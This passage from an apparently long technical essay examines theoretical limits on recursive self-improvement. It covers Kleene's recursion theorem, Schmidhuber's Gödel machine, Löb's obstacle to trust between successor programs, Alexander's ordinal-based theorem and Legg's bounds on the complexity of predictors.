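The simulator is limited to *T* steps because some programs run forever. The whole chain takes the text of one program and outputs the text of another. By the recursion theorem, there is a program that applies the chain to its own text. Running it produces a successor, running the successor produces the next, and so on. The evaluator and modifier can be almost anything, including a genetic algorithm. The paper shows that when the modifier searches for proofs and the evaluator checks them, the construction matches the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial.

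One equation in the paper doesn't fit this description. It uses a version of the recursion theorem that makes the program compute the same function as the text that comes out of the chain. The successor would then give exactly the same answers as the original and could differ only in things like speed. The construction needs a program that prints its successor. Fenner's version of the theorem supplies one directly, and the definitions in the paper's appendix describe one, so the construction still works.

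The paper also proves that its programs are complete, meaning that they can turn themselves into any other program in a finite number of steps. A program can edit every part of itself, including the part that does the editing. To replace that part, it stores the new version as inactive data, hands control to it, and only then overwrites the old one. To reach a given target, the proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that tries all strings in order of length. Like any brute-force search through source code, this would rarely finish in practice. The theorem also requires a free choice of modifier. Under the paper's definitions, each program has exactly one next version, so a program whose modifier returns every text unchanged will never become anything else. The proof therefore shows only that for every target, some modifier would reach it.

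Rice's theorem also limits the evaluator. If a goal depends only on what a program computes, and some programs reach the passing score while others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it passes. Zhang and colleagues avoid this limit by judging only the first *T* steps, so their evaluator can miss anything that happens later. Many individual cases are still easy to decide. For example, anyone who reads the delay-removing program can prove that lowering `n` will shorten the delay.

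Their necessity theorem is the most relevant to a minimum. It has three premises:

- Self-containment: nobody supplies the system with any part of its own source code.
- Directedness: the system computes each modification itself, from its current source and any inputs it receives. These inputs may include rewards from outside.
- Completeness: the system can write any content to any region of its source and leave the rest unchanged, and it still has this ability afterwards.

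A system that can rewrite its own program must be able to output its entire source, because even an edit that changes nothing has to produce a successor that matches the original symbol for symbol. A finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself along with anything else, so the system must consist of a body, a description of the whole body, and an interpreter that reads the description and expands it, as a quine does.

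The last premise is too strong as written, because no program can satisfy it for every possible edit. A program that overwrote its own interpreter with zeros, for example, would lose its abilities. The premise presumably covers only edits that leave the interpreter working. A more serious gap is that the theorem's architecture is supposed to include a simulator, but nothing in the proof requires one. The argument shows that a system of this kind must be able to describe itself, but not that it must be able to simulate itself, which is the further ability the authors call introspection.

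The threshold remains a conjecture, which has an informal and a formal version. In the informal version, improvement continues at or above a critical level of self-modelling and degrades or stalls below it, so reaching that level would be both necessary and sufficient. The formal version claims only a necessary condition, that a system can't sustain recursive self-modification if its first program lacks the introspective architecture. The authors add that having that architecture wouldn't guarantee rising performance. They have no single scale on which to place the threshold, and they list as an open problem whether the change there is sharp or gradual.

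The program that adds one to its delay is a problem even for the weaker version, because it modifies itself forever and contains neither a simulator nor an evaluator. If it counts as introspective because it simulates itself for zero steps and accepts every result, the threshold rules out very little.

Zhang and colleagues also find only fragments of introspection in current language models. An agent that rewrites its scaffold usually leaves the underlying model unchanged. The model has no established access to its own weights (its parameters), which are far too large to fit into the text it can process at once. The evidence is mixed on whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it. Song and colleagues found that models were no better at predicting their own grammatical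 judgements than other models with similar knowledge. Zhang and colleagues present their conclusion as an assessment of how models are built and say it doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone. It is also unclear how much the size of the weights matters, since a program can edit a file larger than its working memory one piece at a time.

### Evolution and outside editors

Evolution has produced better organisms for billions of years, even though bacteria have no model of themselves and no organism simulates its own genome before reproducing. This is evidence that improvement can continue without introspection. It is not evidence against von Neumann's architecture, because every organism has a description of itself in its genes and the machinery to read it.

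Zhang and colleagues answer this with the premise of directedness. Mutations are blind, so the organism doesn't compute them, and the theorem doesn't apply. That is correct, but they also identify blind change with the degenerative processes that von Neumann placed below his critical size. Von Neumann's lectures support the opposite view. Living organisms were his main example of what happens above the critical size, and random changes to the tape were how his machines could acquire new devices that their offspring would inherit. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describes his goal as finding the minimum complexity for evolution by natural selection, since he regarded self-replication alone as trivial and possible even for crystals.

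Mahoney also excluded evolution from recursive self-improvement, because the "goal" of evolution is competitive fitness and organisms have other goals, such as eating and not dying. One can define the term that way, but the definition doesn't help show that a process needs a model of itself to keep producing better results.

In other cases the editor is separate from the part that changes. When people train a neural network, a separate program adjusts the weights, and the network needs no description of them. Two programs could take turns improving each other's source files without either having to describe itself. The program that edits its own code every night is an even simpler case, because it can open its own file.

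Zhang and colleagues reply that their theorem covers only self-contained systems. If an operator or a piece of hardware gives a system its own code, the system doesn't need the reflective architecture, but in their view its self-modification is then no longer autonomous. This reply answers the objection but excludes most practical cases from the theorem, since hardly any program on an ordinary computer is self-contained in this sense. If the operating system and disk were counted as part of the system, it would contain both a description of the program, in the source file, and something to run it. But the same is true of any computer that has a program and its source code on the disk, and the great majority of those never improve themselves.

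### Does a program have to understand itself?

Yampolskiy raises a different worry, that a program complex enough to improve itself might be more complex than it can understand. He points out that a squirrel lacks the mental capacity to understand how a squirrel's brain works. If the same is true at every level of intelligence, no program will ever understand itself. He adds that the intelligence needed for self-understanding might grow exponentially with complexity, in which case a program could start out able to analyse itself completely and lose that ability as it improved. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

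Improving a system doesn't require understanding all of it. Evolution improved squirrels' brains without any squirrel understanding the process. Human programmers work more deliberately, but few if any understand every part of a modern operating system. They improve it by changing one part and running tests. A program can do the same with its own code if the parts are separate enough that changing one mostly leaves the others unaffected.

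Yampolskiy also describes an infinite regress, in which a program that models itself completely needs all its memory for the model and has none left to record the result. Any added memory becomes part of the system, so the program has to model that too. Quines show that a complete description doesn't lead to this regress. Complete simulation is harder, and Zhang and colleagues avoid it by stopping after *T* steps. A program can often test whether an edit helps without simulating itself, by running the edited copy on test problems, on a second machine if necessary, and checking the score.

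He even sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, then modifies itself and solves it. The modification was one of the original program's steps toward the solution, so the original could solve the problem after all, which is a contradiction. In the discussion under the online post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, one commenter reduces a similar argument to the claim that a machine can only build machines it could already simulate, and answers that the machine it builds may run much faster than the simulation.

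The delay-removing program shows why this answer is enough. Suppose the program must also solve an easy problem after its delay, with a deadline of 600,000 steps in total. The original has a delay of a million steps and will miss the deadline, but its successor after half a million edits will meet it. The two can solve the same problems with unlimited time, and the contradiction arises only if "can solve" ignores time.

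The Munchausen obstacle is harder to dismiss. It is a version of the case in which programs at one level can improve their own code but more capable programs can't, because their code has become too tangled. Whether that happens depends on whether, as a program improves, its code gets harder to change faster than the program gets better at changing code. Both rates depend on the particular program, and Kleene's theorem holds whatever they are, so we can't use it to determine whether the obstacle occurs.

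## Improvements accepted only on proof

A program could protect itself from harmful edits, including those that tangle its code, by accepting only edits that it can prove beneficial. The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) describes in *Gödel Machines*. He proves that every change the machine makes to itself is optimal in a particular sense.

### How the Gödel machine works

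The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. A problem solver deals with the outside world and can use any known method, good or bad. A proof searcher looks for provable improvements, using axioms about:

- the hardware: how each instruction changes the memory, and what it costs;
- the environment: whatever the designers know or assume about how it responds to the machine;
- the initial software: the text of both programs;
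- the utility: the quantity to maximise, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life;
- arithmetic, probability and the handling of text.

The axioms are part of the software they describe, which is no more circular than a quine.

The searcher looks for proofs by running many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. A technique can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording the contents of part of the memory as a fact, so it can't add an invalid step. Recording facts from memory lets the machine use its experience in proofs. For example, it can run a program and record the output, which is sometimes the fastest way to find out what the program outputs.

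The machine changes itself in four steps:

1. A proof technique writes a candidate program that would rewrite the machine.
2. The technique tries to prove the target theorem: at a stated time *t*, switching to the candidate has higher utility than leaving the machine as it is, which includes continuing to search for other candidates.
3. A built-in routine checks that the last line of the proof has this form and that there is still time before *t*.
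4. The routine sets a switch, waits until *t* has passed, and hands control to the candidate.

The candidate can then rewrite the problem solver, the searcher and even the axioms. It can also replace the utility function, but only if the replacement is provably better according to the old one.

Suppose the problem solver begins with the useless delay loop from the self-editing quine. If the hardware axioms imply that each pass takes time and the utility function rewards early answers, a short proof shows that deleting the loop is an improvement. If the axioms leave out how long a pass takes, there may be no such proof, however long the solver searches.

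Schmidhuber expects small rewrites to be easier to justify than complete ones. In his example, a machine controls a hungry agent at 8 p.m. The fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The machine has no time to find the best route, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying at home.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

The global optimality theorem assumes that the utility function can be written in the formal system and that the system is consistent. Under these assumptions, if the machine finds a proof of the target theorem for some candidate and switches to it, then starting that candidate has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one later.

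The proof is short. The option of leaving the machine as it is already includes every better candidate the searcher might find later, along with the time needed to find it. Proving that switching now is better than leaving the machine alone therefore also proves that it is better than waiting. This prevents the machine from accepting a small gain that would make it miss a larger one.

The guarantee requires the relevant axioms to be true. Consistency isn't enough, because consistent axioms can be false. If the axioms describe a cliff as a level road, for example, the machine might correctly derive that it should drive off the cliff.

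"Optimal" also has a narrow meaning here. A rewrite is compared only with what this particular searcher would find if it kept searching, so a much better rewrite that it would never find doesn't count. The theorem holds even for a machine that never finds a proof and so never changes.

The theorem leaves open whether any improvement is provable. Schmidhuber acknowledges that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the Gödel machine never proves a target theorem. Even with unlimited computing power, it must ignore improvements whose benefit doesn't follow from its axioms. Zhang and colleagues use Rice's theorem to show that an evaluator that always gives a verdict on what programs compute will misjudge some of them. The Gödel machine accepts only changes it can prove beneficial, so it risks missing good ones.

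In a later paper also called *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber writes that these limits shouldn't worry us, because if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". But programmers routinely adopt useful changes by testing them, without proof.

### The cost of finding a proof

Even if a proof exists, the machine has to find it in time. Schmidhuber's suggested searcher works in phases and gives shorter proof techniques more time. In phase *i*, a technique of *l* bits, where *l* is at most *i*, may run for up to 2^(*i* − *l*) steps. No technique is the beginning of another, which keeps the phase's total to at most 2^*i* steps.

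Suppose a 20-bit technique would find a proof in 1,000 steps. It first gets enough time in phase 30, when it is allowed 2^10, or 1,024, steps. By the end of that phase, the searcher has used up to about two billion steps. To within a small factor, the search takes about a million (2^20) times as many steps as running the right technique alone. A computer that does a billion steps per second would need about two seconds.

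If the technique is 100 bits long, which is only about a dozen characters of ordinary text, the factor is about 2^100, or 10^30. At a billion billion steps per second, the same search could take 80 million years.

Schmidhuber proves that this searcher is "asymptotically optimal", meaning that if some technique finds proofs of difficulty *k* in *f*(*k*) steps, the searcher needs at most a constant times *f*(*k*). The constant is the factor just calculated, and asymptotic notation omits it because it doesn't depend on *k*. In the later paper, Schmidhuber criticises earlier methods for hiding constants that are typically far above 10^1000. His own initial searcher would reach a factor of 10^1000 if the shortest suitable technique had about 3,300 bits, or some 415 characters. The Gödel machine has the advantage that it may be able to reduce the constant by rewriting its searcher, but it has to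 find the first proof with the original one.

Prior knowledge can make the search much faster. The searcher can start with any probability distribution over techniques, and the search takes longer by a factor of one divided by the probability of the right one. If the designers give that technique a probability of 1 in 1,000, the factor is about 1,000, whatever the technique's length. After a success, the searcher can spend half its time on techniques that build on the one that worked. People can also supply theorems that the machine accepts without proof. Schmidhuber says this could speed up the search enormously but might be dangerous.

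The theorem therefore sets no minimum level of intelligence. It holds even for a machine with a very poor problem solver and a searcher that tries proof techniques blindly. Such a machine will improve itself if its axioms support a proof that some change is an improvement and it runs long enough to find that proof. A much more capable machine will never improve itself if its axioms imply nothing useful. The requirements are therefore adequate axioms and enough search time, and the theorem gives no general minimum for either.

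### Löb's theorem and trust in an equal

Schmidhuber thought it might be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is an improvement, because the change takes almost no time to make and saves time for as long as the machine runs. But if the machine spends the saved time on more searching, the change is worthwhile only if that search finds good rewrites. The proof therefore also seems to require the premise that whatever the machine proves beneficial really is beneficial.

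A theorem of the logician Martin Löb shows why that premise is hard to get. Let *T* be a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, and let □*P* stand for "*T* proves *P*". Löb's theorem is:

If *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*.

*T* can prove "if *P* has a proof in *T*, then *P* is true" only if *T* can prove *P* itself.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves □*P* → *P* but doesn't prove *P*. Then adding "*P* is false" to *T*'s axioms gives another consistent system. The new system proves both that □*P* implies *P* and that *P* is false, so it proves that *T* doesn't prove *P*. This is equivalent to proving that *T* stays consistent when "*P* is false" is added. The new system therefore proves its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's result.

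Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff with showing in 2013 how this obstructs trust between programs. Take a parent program that acts only when *T* proves the action safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same *T*, but finds proofs faster. The obstacle arises as follows:

1. From the successor's code, the parent can prove that if the successor does *b*, then □Safe(*b*).
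2. To approve the successor, it must prove that if the successor does *b*, then Safe(*b*).
3. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs □Safe(*b*) → Safe(*b*).
4. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves this only if it already proves Safe(*b*).

The same argument applies if we replace "safe" with "beneficial". The parent could still approve a successor with ten possible actions by proving each of them safe. But people want a better successor largely because it will do things its parent couldn't work out in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that a theory of trust work even when the parent can't predict the successor's actions. The online post *a simple model of the loebstacle* gives a toy model of a sequence of agents that all use one formal system, and proves that their self-trust fails under certain conditions.

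The parent can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. Call the original system *T*₀, and form *T*₁ by adding the axiom "if *T*₀ proves *P*, then *P*" for every statement *P*. A parent that uses *T*₁ can then infer *P* from a *T*₀ proof of *P*, so it can approve a successor that uses *T*₀. *T*₂ extends *T*₁ in the same way, and so on. A program that uses *T*₃ can have a successor that uses *T*₂, followed by one that uses *T*₁ and then one that uses *T*₀. The chain stops there unless a later program accepts a successor without this kind of proof.

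The loss is smaller than it sounds. A successor with weaker axioms can still be faster and have more memory. The designers could also start with the billionth system, whose description is hardly longer than the third's and whose axioms are all true if those of *T*₀ are. This would allow a billion generations, though a chain built this way must still end.

The post *Vingean Reflection* compares several ways to avoid running out. One of them, Marcello's Waterfall, named after Herreshoff, lets a program trust its future self, but this creates the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is to press a button at some point. The program is confident that its future self will press it, so it waits. The future self reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

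A modified version, the Consistency Waterfall, avoids the paradox. It is named for a weaker kind of trust, in which a parent proves only that its successor's axioms are consistent. The parent can then rely on the successor's proof that a machine will never open a certain valve. If the proof were wrong, the machine would open the valve at some particular step, and the successor's system could verify that step, which would contradict its proof. Consistency isn't enough for the parent to rely on a proof that someone will eventually press a button, because no finite check could refute that claim. So this kind of trust works for prohibitions but not for goals that a program has to achieve at some unspecified time.

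Parametric polymorphism also avoids the paradox. All generations use the same axioms, which refer to an unknown number *κ* of remaining steps of trust. A parent interprets its successor's proofs as if *κ* were one lower. Each generation still uses up a step, but because *κ* is unknown, every generation can follow the same rule. However, a parent can rely on a successor's conclusion only if lowering *κ* doesn't affect it.

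### Alexander's theorem

Samuel Alexander reached a similar conclusion with a measure of intelligence based on ordinals, which extend counting past the whole numbers. The first infinite ordinal is *ω*, followed by *ω* + 1, *ω* + 2, and eventually *ω*·2, *ω*² and much larger ones. Although a sequence of ordinals can increase forever, any decreasing sequence must end. The first step down from *ω* must land on a whole number, and if that number is a billion, at most a billion steps remain.

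Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, represents ordinals with programs that print other programs:

| Program | What it prints | Its ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| `End` | nothing | 0 |
| `Print('End')` | the program for 0 | 1 |
| `Print('Print('End')')` | the program for 1 | 2 |
| a loop that keeps adding another `Print` | the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, forever | *ω* |
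| a program that prints that loop | the program for *ω* | *ω* + 1 |

A program is a notation for an ordinal if everything it prints is also a notation, and its ordinal is the smallest one greater than all of theirs. Alexander takes the smallest set of programs that fits this rule, so it contains only programs built up from ones that print nothing. A quine isn't a notation, because it prints itself and its ordinal would have to be greater than itself.

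An agent "knows" whatever it would eventually list if told to list the facts it knows forever. It is truthful if everything it would list is true. Its score is the smallest ordinal above those of all the programs it knows to be notations. It has to notice the pattern in the finite cases to reach *ω*, and it has to find patterns among patterns to go much further. Alexander conjectures that each such step takes more intelligence than the last. No program can list all the notations and nothing else, since it would itself be a notation and would have to print itself. So every agent has notations it doesn't know.

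*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) gives a less technical version of the main theorem. If a truthful parent X creates a truthful child Y, and X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful, then X scores higher than Y.

To prove it, suppose we tell Y to keep listing, forever, the programs it knows to be notations. X can write a program P that prints the same list by pasting Y's code into a general simulator. X knows that Y is truthful, so it can infer, without running P, that everything P prints is a notation, which makes P a notation too. P's ordinal is the smallest one above everything on Y's list, which is Y's score. Since X knows that P is a notation, X's score must be higher.

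If every parent in a chain knows its child's code and truthfulness, the scores fall with every generation. The scores are ordinals, which can't fall forever, so the chain must end, although the theorem sets no limit on its length. The theorem also covers a program that rewrites itself, if we treat the new version as the child. Alexander compares the result to the Knight-Darwin law in biology, which holds that no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation.

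In 2019 he suggested that his results "disprove, or at least severely limit" the possibility of an intelligence explosion. How well this holds depends on four premises.

**Knowledge includes all its consequences.** If an agent knows A and knows that A implies B, then it knows B, however long that would take to work out. Real programs have limited time, so a child might reach larger ordinals in an hour than its parent would in a year. Under this premise, two agents with the same axioms get the same score even if one is a million times faster. The measure therefore reflects the strength of an agent's axioms more than how well it reasons, and Alexander suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name.

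A child can also learn from the world after its creation. In Alexander's example, a mathematics professor tells an agent about a large ordinal. Alexander replies that we could give the parent all the child's observations before comparing the two. That preserves the theorem, but the parent in this comparison knows more than it did when it created the child. The child could still outrank the parent as it was then.

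**The parent knows that the child is truthful.** Without this premise, scores can rise forever. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a parent X can get its own code and write a program that lists all the notations X knows. X can then build a child that knows everything X knows, plus the fact that this program is a notation. If X is truthful, the new fact is true and the child scores higher than X. The child and its descendants can do the same. X can't know that its child is truthful, because it would then know that it is truthful itself, which Alexander notes is impossible for an idealised agent that knows its own code. The theorem therefore limits which children a parent can certify, not which it can build.

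Building this stronger child also takes no creativity, since each parent follows the same procedure. That weakens the case for treating the score as a measure of intelligence.

Two agents could each write half of a child's code and keep their half secret. If they trust each other, both can trust the child, but the theorem doesn't apply because neither knows all of the child's code. Alexander suggests that collaboration between agents may therefore be essential, and that creating only one advanced AI would limit how far it could reproduce. The exception is narrower if one agent created both parents by itself, because that agent would outrank the child if it could infer the child's code and truthfulness.

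If one parent learned the secret other half of the code, the child would be no worse, but the parent's score would rise because it could now include everything the child knew about ordinals. The proof doesn't depend on X having created Y, so an agent that read a stranger's code and learned that the stranger was truthful would outrank the stranger too.

**Speed doesn't count.** Alexander accepts that the child might run too fast for its parent to feasibly simulate, and that descendants might be better at solving practical problems. A program could score higher every night on a fixed set of a thousand programming problems while its ordinal score fell, and for most practical purposes that would be self-improvement.

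### What the two results have in common

In both results, a program can be certain about its successor only if the successor is mathematically weaker. The successor has fewer axioms about which proofs to trust in the chain from Löb's theorem, and a lower ordinal score in Alexander's theorem. More speed or ingenuity doesn't help, because both arguments apply even to a program with unlimited time to think. No level of intelligence frees a program from this limit, so neither result gives a threshold for self-improvement.

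They aren't quite the same result, however. Logicians have constructed infinite sequences of theories in which each theory trusts the next, which seems to conflict with Alexander's conclusion that such chains must end. He answers that those constructions work only in weaker languages and don't apply to agents that understand sufficiently strong concepts. His own proof relies on the concept of a notation, which lets the parent turn its trust in the child into knowledge of a larger ordinal.

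### Accepting probable improvement

A program that accepts probable improvement can avoid this limitation. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Löb's theorem turns a proof that "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true" into a proof of *P*. An agent that expects to be right about 99% of the time when it is 99% confident can't use that expectation to become certain of an arbitrary statement. Someone who appears to be Demski says in a comment under the post *seeking collaborators* that they lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, because probabilistic results seem strong enough and have less suspicious solutions.

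*Understanding Trust* contains some of the positive results. In the paper, one version of an agent trusts another if the first doesn't prefer to modify the second. The agents use updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. The first theorem covers an agent that chooses its responses to every possible situation at once. If only the agent's outward behaviour affects its utility, then for every plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

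Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because a realistic agent can't plan for everything in advance. It's more realistic for an agent to make one choice at a time, but then it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. Two green choices earn it $10, two red ones earn it $5, and one of each earns it nothing. If it expects to choose red the other time, it will choose red this time too. The paper's next theorem rules out such failures with what Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

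These theorems also leave out much of the benefit of self-improvement, because their agents already choose what they expect to be best, with no limit on computing, and so gain nothing from a faster algorithm. A theorem that an agent has no reason to change itself is useful for preserving its safety, but it doesn't show that a weak program can build a better one.

Small risks can also accumulate. If each generation has a 1% chance of introducing a fatal flaw, a chain has only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred generations, and it will almost certainly fail eventually. A chain can have a real chance of lasting forever only if the risk per generation falls fast enough. For example, if the risks in successive generations are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chain has a 50% chance of never failing. A program's ability matters here too, because a better programmer may make fewer fatal mistakes, and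 people would have to measure how many fewer.

Proof doesn't remove every risk. Schmidhuber points out that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic Gödel machine could only establish that a statement is true with some probability. He preferred proof to testing because, in the worst case, measuring a program's performance over a machine's whole life would take that whole life, so the machine could test only one program.

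Tests can be shorter if people accept less certainty. Some of Schmidhuber's earlier programs undid a self-modification unless rewards had come in faster since they made it. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine of Wang, Piękos and colleagues also replace proof with tests.

A program can also combine proof and measurement. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifications carry proofs, and argues that progress in verification and language models makes this worth revisiting. Such a proof need not cover the program's entire future. If the program that edits itself every night tries to speed up its search, it could prove that the new code gives the same answers as the old, then time both to see which is faster.

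## How complex a capable program must be

None of the results about proof sets a minimum level of ability. The nearest thing to a proved minimum is a result about prediction. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that a program able to learn every pattern up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.

### The complexity of a good predictor

Legg's predictors work on endless sequences of zeros and ones. At each step, a predictor takes the bits so far and predicts the next one. It can use any finite amount of time and memory, but it must always produce a prediction. It "learns to predict" a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, so that every prediction after some point is right, though nobody has to know when it has reached that point.

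Legg considers the sequences that some program can print. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it forever, so 010101... has very low complexity. Legg asks about predictors that learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*.

Some complex sequences are easy to learn. One example is a million coin tosses followed by zeros forever. A program that prints this sequence almost certainly needs about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 will make about half a million mistakes and then no more. However, no simple predictor can learn all the sequences up to a high complexity.

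To prove this, take any predictor *p* and write a program that works as follows:

1. Run *p* before there are any bits to see, and print the opposite of its guess.
2. Run *p* on all the bits printed so far, and print the opposite of its guess.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

For example, if *p* starts by guessing 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat, the program prints 101010... and *p* is wrong every time. The program consists of *p* and a short loop. Let *K*(*p*) be the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as *p*, and let *c* be the length of the loop. The complexity of the sequence is then at most *K*(*p*) + *c*. If that were *n* or less, *p* would have to learn the sequence, but it never gets a single bit right. Therefore

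*K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*.

If the loop takes 200 bits, say, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 must have a complexity above 9,800.

Random guessing doesn't help the predictor, because the program can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess 0 or 1 and print the less likely bit. The predictor will then do hardly any better than a coin toss.

A single sequence can require a complex predictor. A program could count the mistakes made by every predictor shorter than *n* bits and always copy the prediction of the one with the fewest so far. If each bit of a sequence is the opposite of what this program predicts, the current leader makes another mistake at every bit. There are only finitely many of these predictors, so all of them keep making mistakes forever, and none learns the sequence.

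The lower bound is nearly exact, because a predictor only slightly more complex than *n* can do the job. Let *h* be the number of programs of at most *n* bits that go on printing forever. The predictor has *h* built in, and after seeing *k* bits it makes its next guess like this:

1. It runs all the programs of at most *n* bits side by side until *h* of them have each printed *k* + 1 bits.
2. Among those, it looks for programs whose first *k* bits match the ones it has seen.
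3. It takes the first match, in a fixed order, and guesses that program's next bit.

Once *k* is large enough, the programs that stop printing have dropped out, and only the *h* that print forever are left. At least one of them prints the right sequence. Any that print a different sequence eventually fail to match, and once all of these have failed, every guess is right.

There are fewer than 2^(*n* + 1) programs of at most *n* bits, so the number *h* takes at most *n* + 1 bits, plus about 2 log₂(*n* + 1) bits to mark where it ends. For *n* = 10,000, the total is about 10,028 bits. The simplest predictor that learns everything up to 10,000 bits therefore has a complexity between 9,800 bits and about 10,028 bits plus the length of the fixed code.

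### What the bound leaves out

This is a necessary minimum with a matching upper bound, and no one has such a result for self-improvement. But Legg gives no value for *c*, which depends on the reference machine, and when *n* is below *c* the minimum excludes no programs.

The sequences that require a complex predictor are also ones that no computer could print in practice. Legg proved that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence that some program can print reasonably fast, meaning that from some point on the program needs fewer than 2^*k* steps to reach the *k*th bit. After seeing *k* bits, this predictor runs every program of up to *k* bits for 2^(*k* + 1) steps and predicts the next bit by copying the first program whose output matches the bits seen so far. The same method works with a far more generous limit, such as 2^(2^*k*) steps, so a simple predictor with unlimited time can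 learn every sequence that a real computer could print.

Legg's short predictor would need that unlimited time, though. To predict the 51st bit, it runs about 2^51 programs for 2^51 steps each, which would take about 160,000 years at a billion billion steps per second.

If the predictor has a time limit, complexity matters again. A program can run a predictor and print the opposite of each prediction, taking hardly any longer per bit than the predictor does. A predictor that needs a second per bit will therefore get every bit wrong on some sequence that takes barely more than a second per bit to print. Legg's argument works for any measure on which flipping a bit adds little complexity, including measures that count both running time and length. A powerful predictor must score high on a measure that counts both, but it could be short and slow or long and fast.

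Legg extends the result to agents that choose actions to earn rewards, such as those the Legg-Hutter measure ranks, because these agents have to predict which actions will earn rewards. But the proof doesn't involve a program changing itself, and an excellent predictor might have no access to its own code. To turn Legg's bound into a minimum for self-improvement, someone would have to show that self-improvement requires learning to predict every sequence up to some complexity. In general it doesn't, because the delay-removing program improves itself a million times and can't predict anything.

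### Chaitin's theorem

The second half of Legg's paper covers what people can prove about powerful predictors. Its main result is closely related to a theorem of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Chaitin proved that for any consistent formal system strong enough to reason about programs, there is a number *L* such that the system can't prove any particular string's Kolmogorov complexity to be greater than *L*.

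To see why, consider a program that goes through all the system's proofs in order until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity above *L*, then prints that string. Suppose that everything in this program except the number *L* takes 1,000 bits. If *L* is 1,100, writing it down takes about 17 more, for a total of about 1,017 bits. If the program found such a proof, it would print the string, so the string's complexity would be at most about 1,017. Each step of the run can be proved in the system, so the system would prove both that the string's complexity is above 1,100 and that it isn't. A consistent system can't do that, so no such proof exists.

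The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity far above 1,100, but this system can't prove that it is even above 1,100. The lower bounds on complexity that the system can prove for particular strings all fall below one fixed limit.

Suppose the system could prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. Legg's lower bound has a short proof, so the system could also prove that the predictor's complexity is above *n* − *c*. Chaitin's theorem rules out such a proof when *n* is large. So beyond some value of *n*, the system can't prove that any particular predictor is this powerful, although such predictors exist. Legg proved this directly, using a program that searches for proofs. He estimated that the limit is around *n* = 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine.

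For example, the system can prove that the predictor with *h* built in works if the built-in value is right. For *n* = 2,000, there are about 2^2,001 possible values. A value that is too high makes the predictor wait forever for programs that have stopped printing, and one that is too low may make it stop waiting before the program it needs has caught up. The system can prove that one of the candidates works, but if 2,000 is beyond its limit, it can't prove which. Adding the right value as an axiom would fix this, but someone would first have to obtain roughly 2,000 bits of information that the system can't supply.

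Legg concludes that mathematics can't be used to discover extremely powerful learning algorithms and that, beyond some point, developing general predictors has to be mainly experimental. I think this is too strong a reading of the theorem.

The theorem concerns predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences nobody could compute in practice. In the same paper, Legg proves that a short predictor can learn all the sequences that programs can print reasonably fast. Experiments wouldn't identify the more powerful predictors either. A predictor can make any finite number of mistakes and still count as learning a sequence, so no finite test can confirm or refute that it does.

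### The smallest seed program

Yampolskiy's second unknown was the minimum size of a seed program. An upper bound is simple to prove in principle, because if a million-bit seed program works, the minimum is at most a million bits.

It may be impossible to prove that no shorter program works. Suppose that whether a program is a seed depends only on what it computes, including the successor it prints, and not on how fast it runs. Then the smallest seed program has no shorter equivalent, since a shorter equivalent would be a smaller seed. But a formal system can't prove this of any program much longer than the system's own description. If it could, a short program could search for such a proof and then run the long program the proof was about, which would make the short program a shorter equivalent. So someone might find the smallest seed program and be unable to prove that it was the smallest.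 If Legg's estimate carries over, this could happen with a program of little more than 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters.

The system may still be able to prove weaker lower bounds. Legg's theorem gives such bounds for a whole class of programs without identifying any program in the class.

The argument also fails if a seed program must work within a time limit, because the program that searches for a proof would be much slower than the one it imitates. With a time limit, people could in principle find the exact minimum by running every shorter program for the allowed time, though there would usually be far too many to run.

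*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests measuring von Neumann's critical size in a similar way, by the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing machine. Self-reproduction takes so little code that the exact minimum might be provable in a simple enough language.

### Rice's theorem

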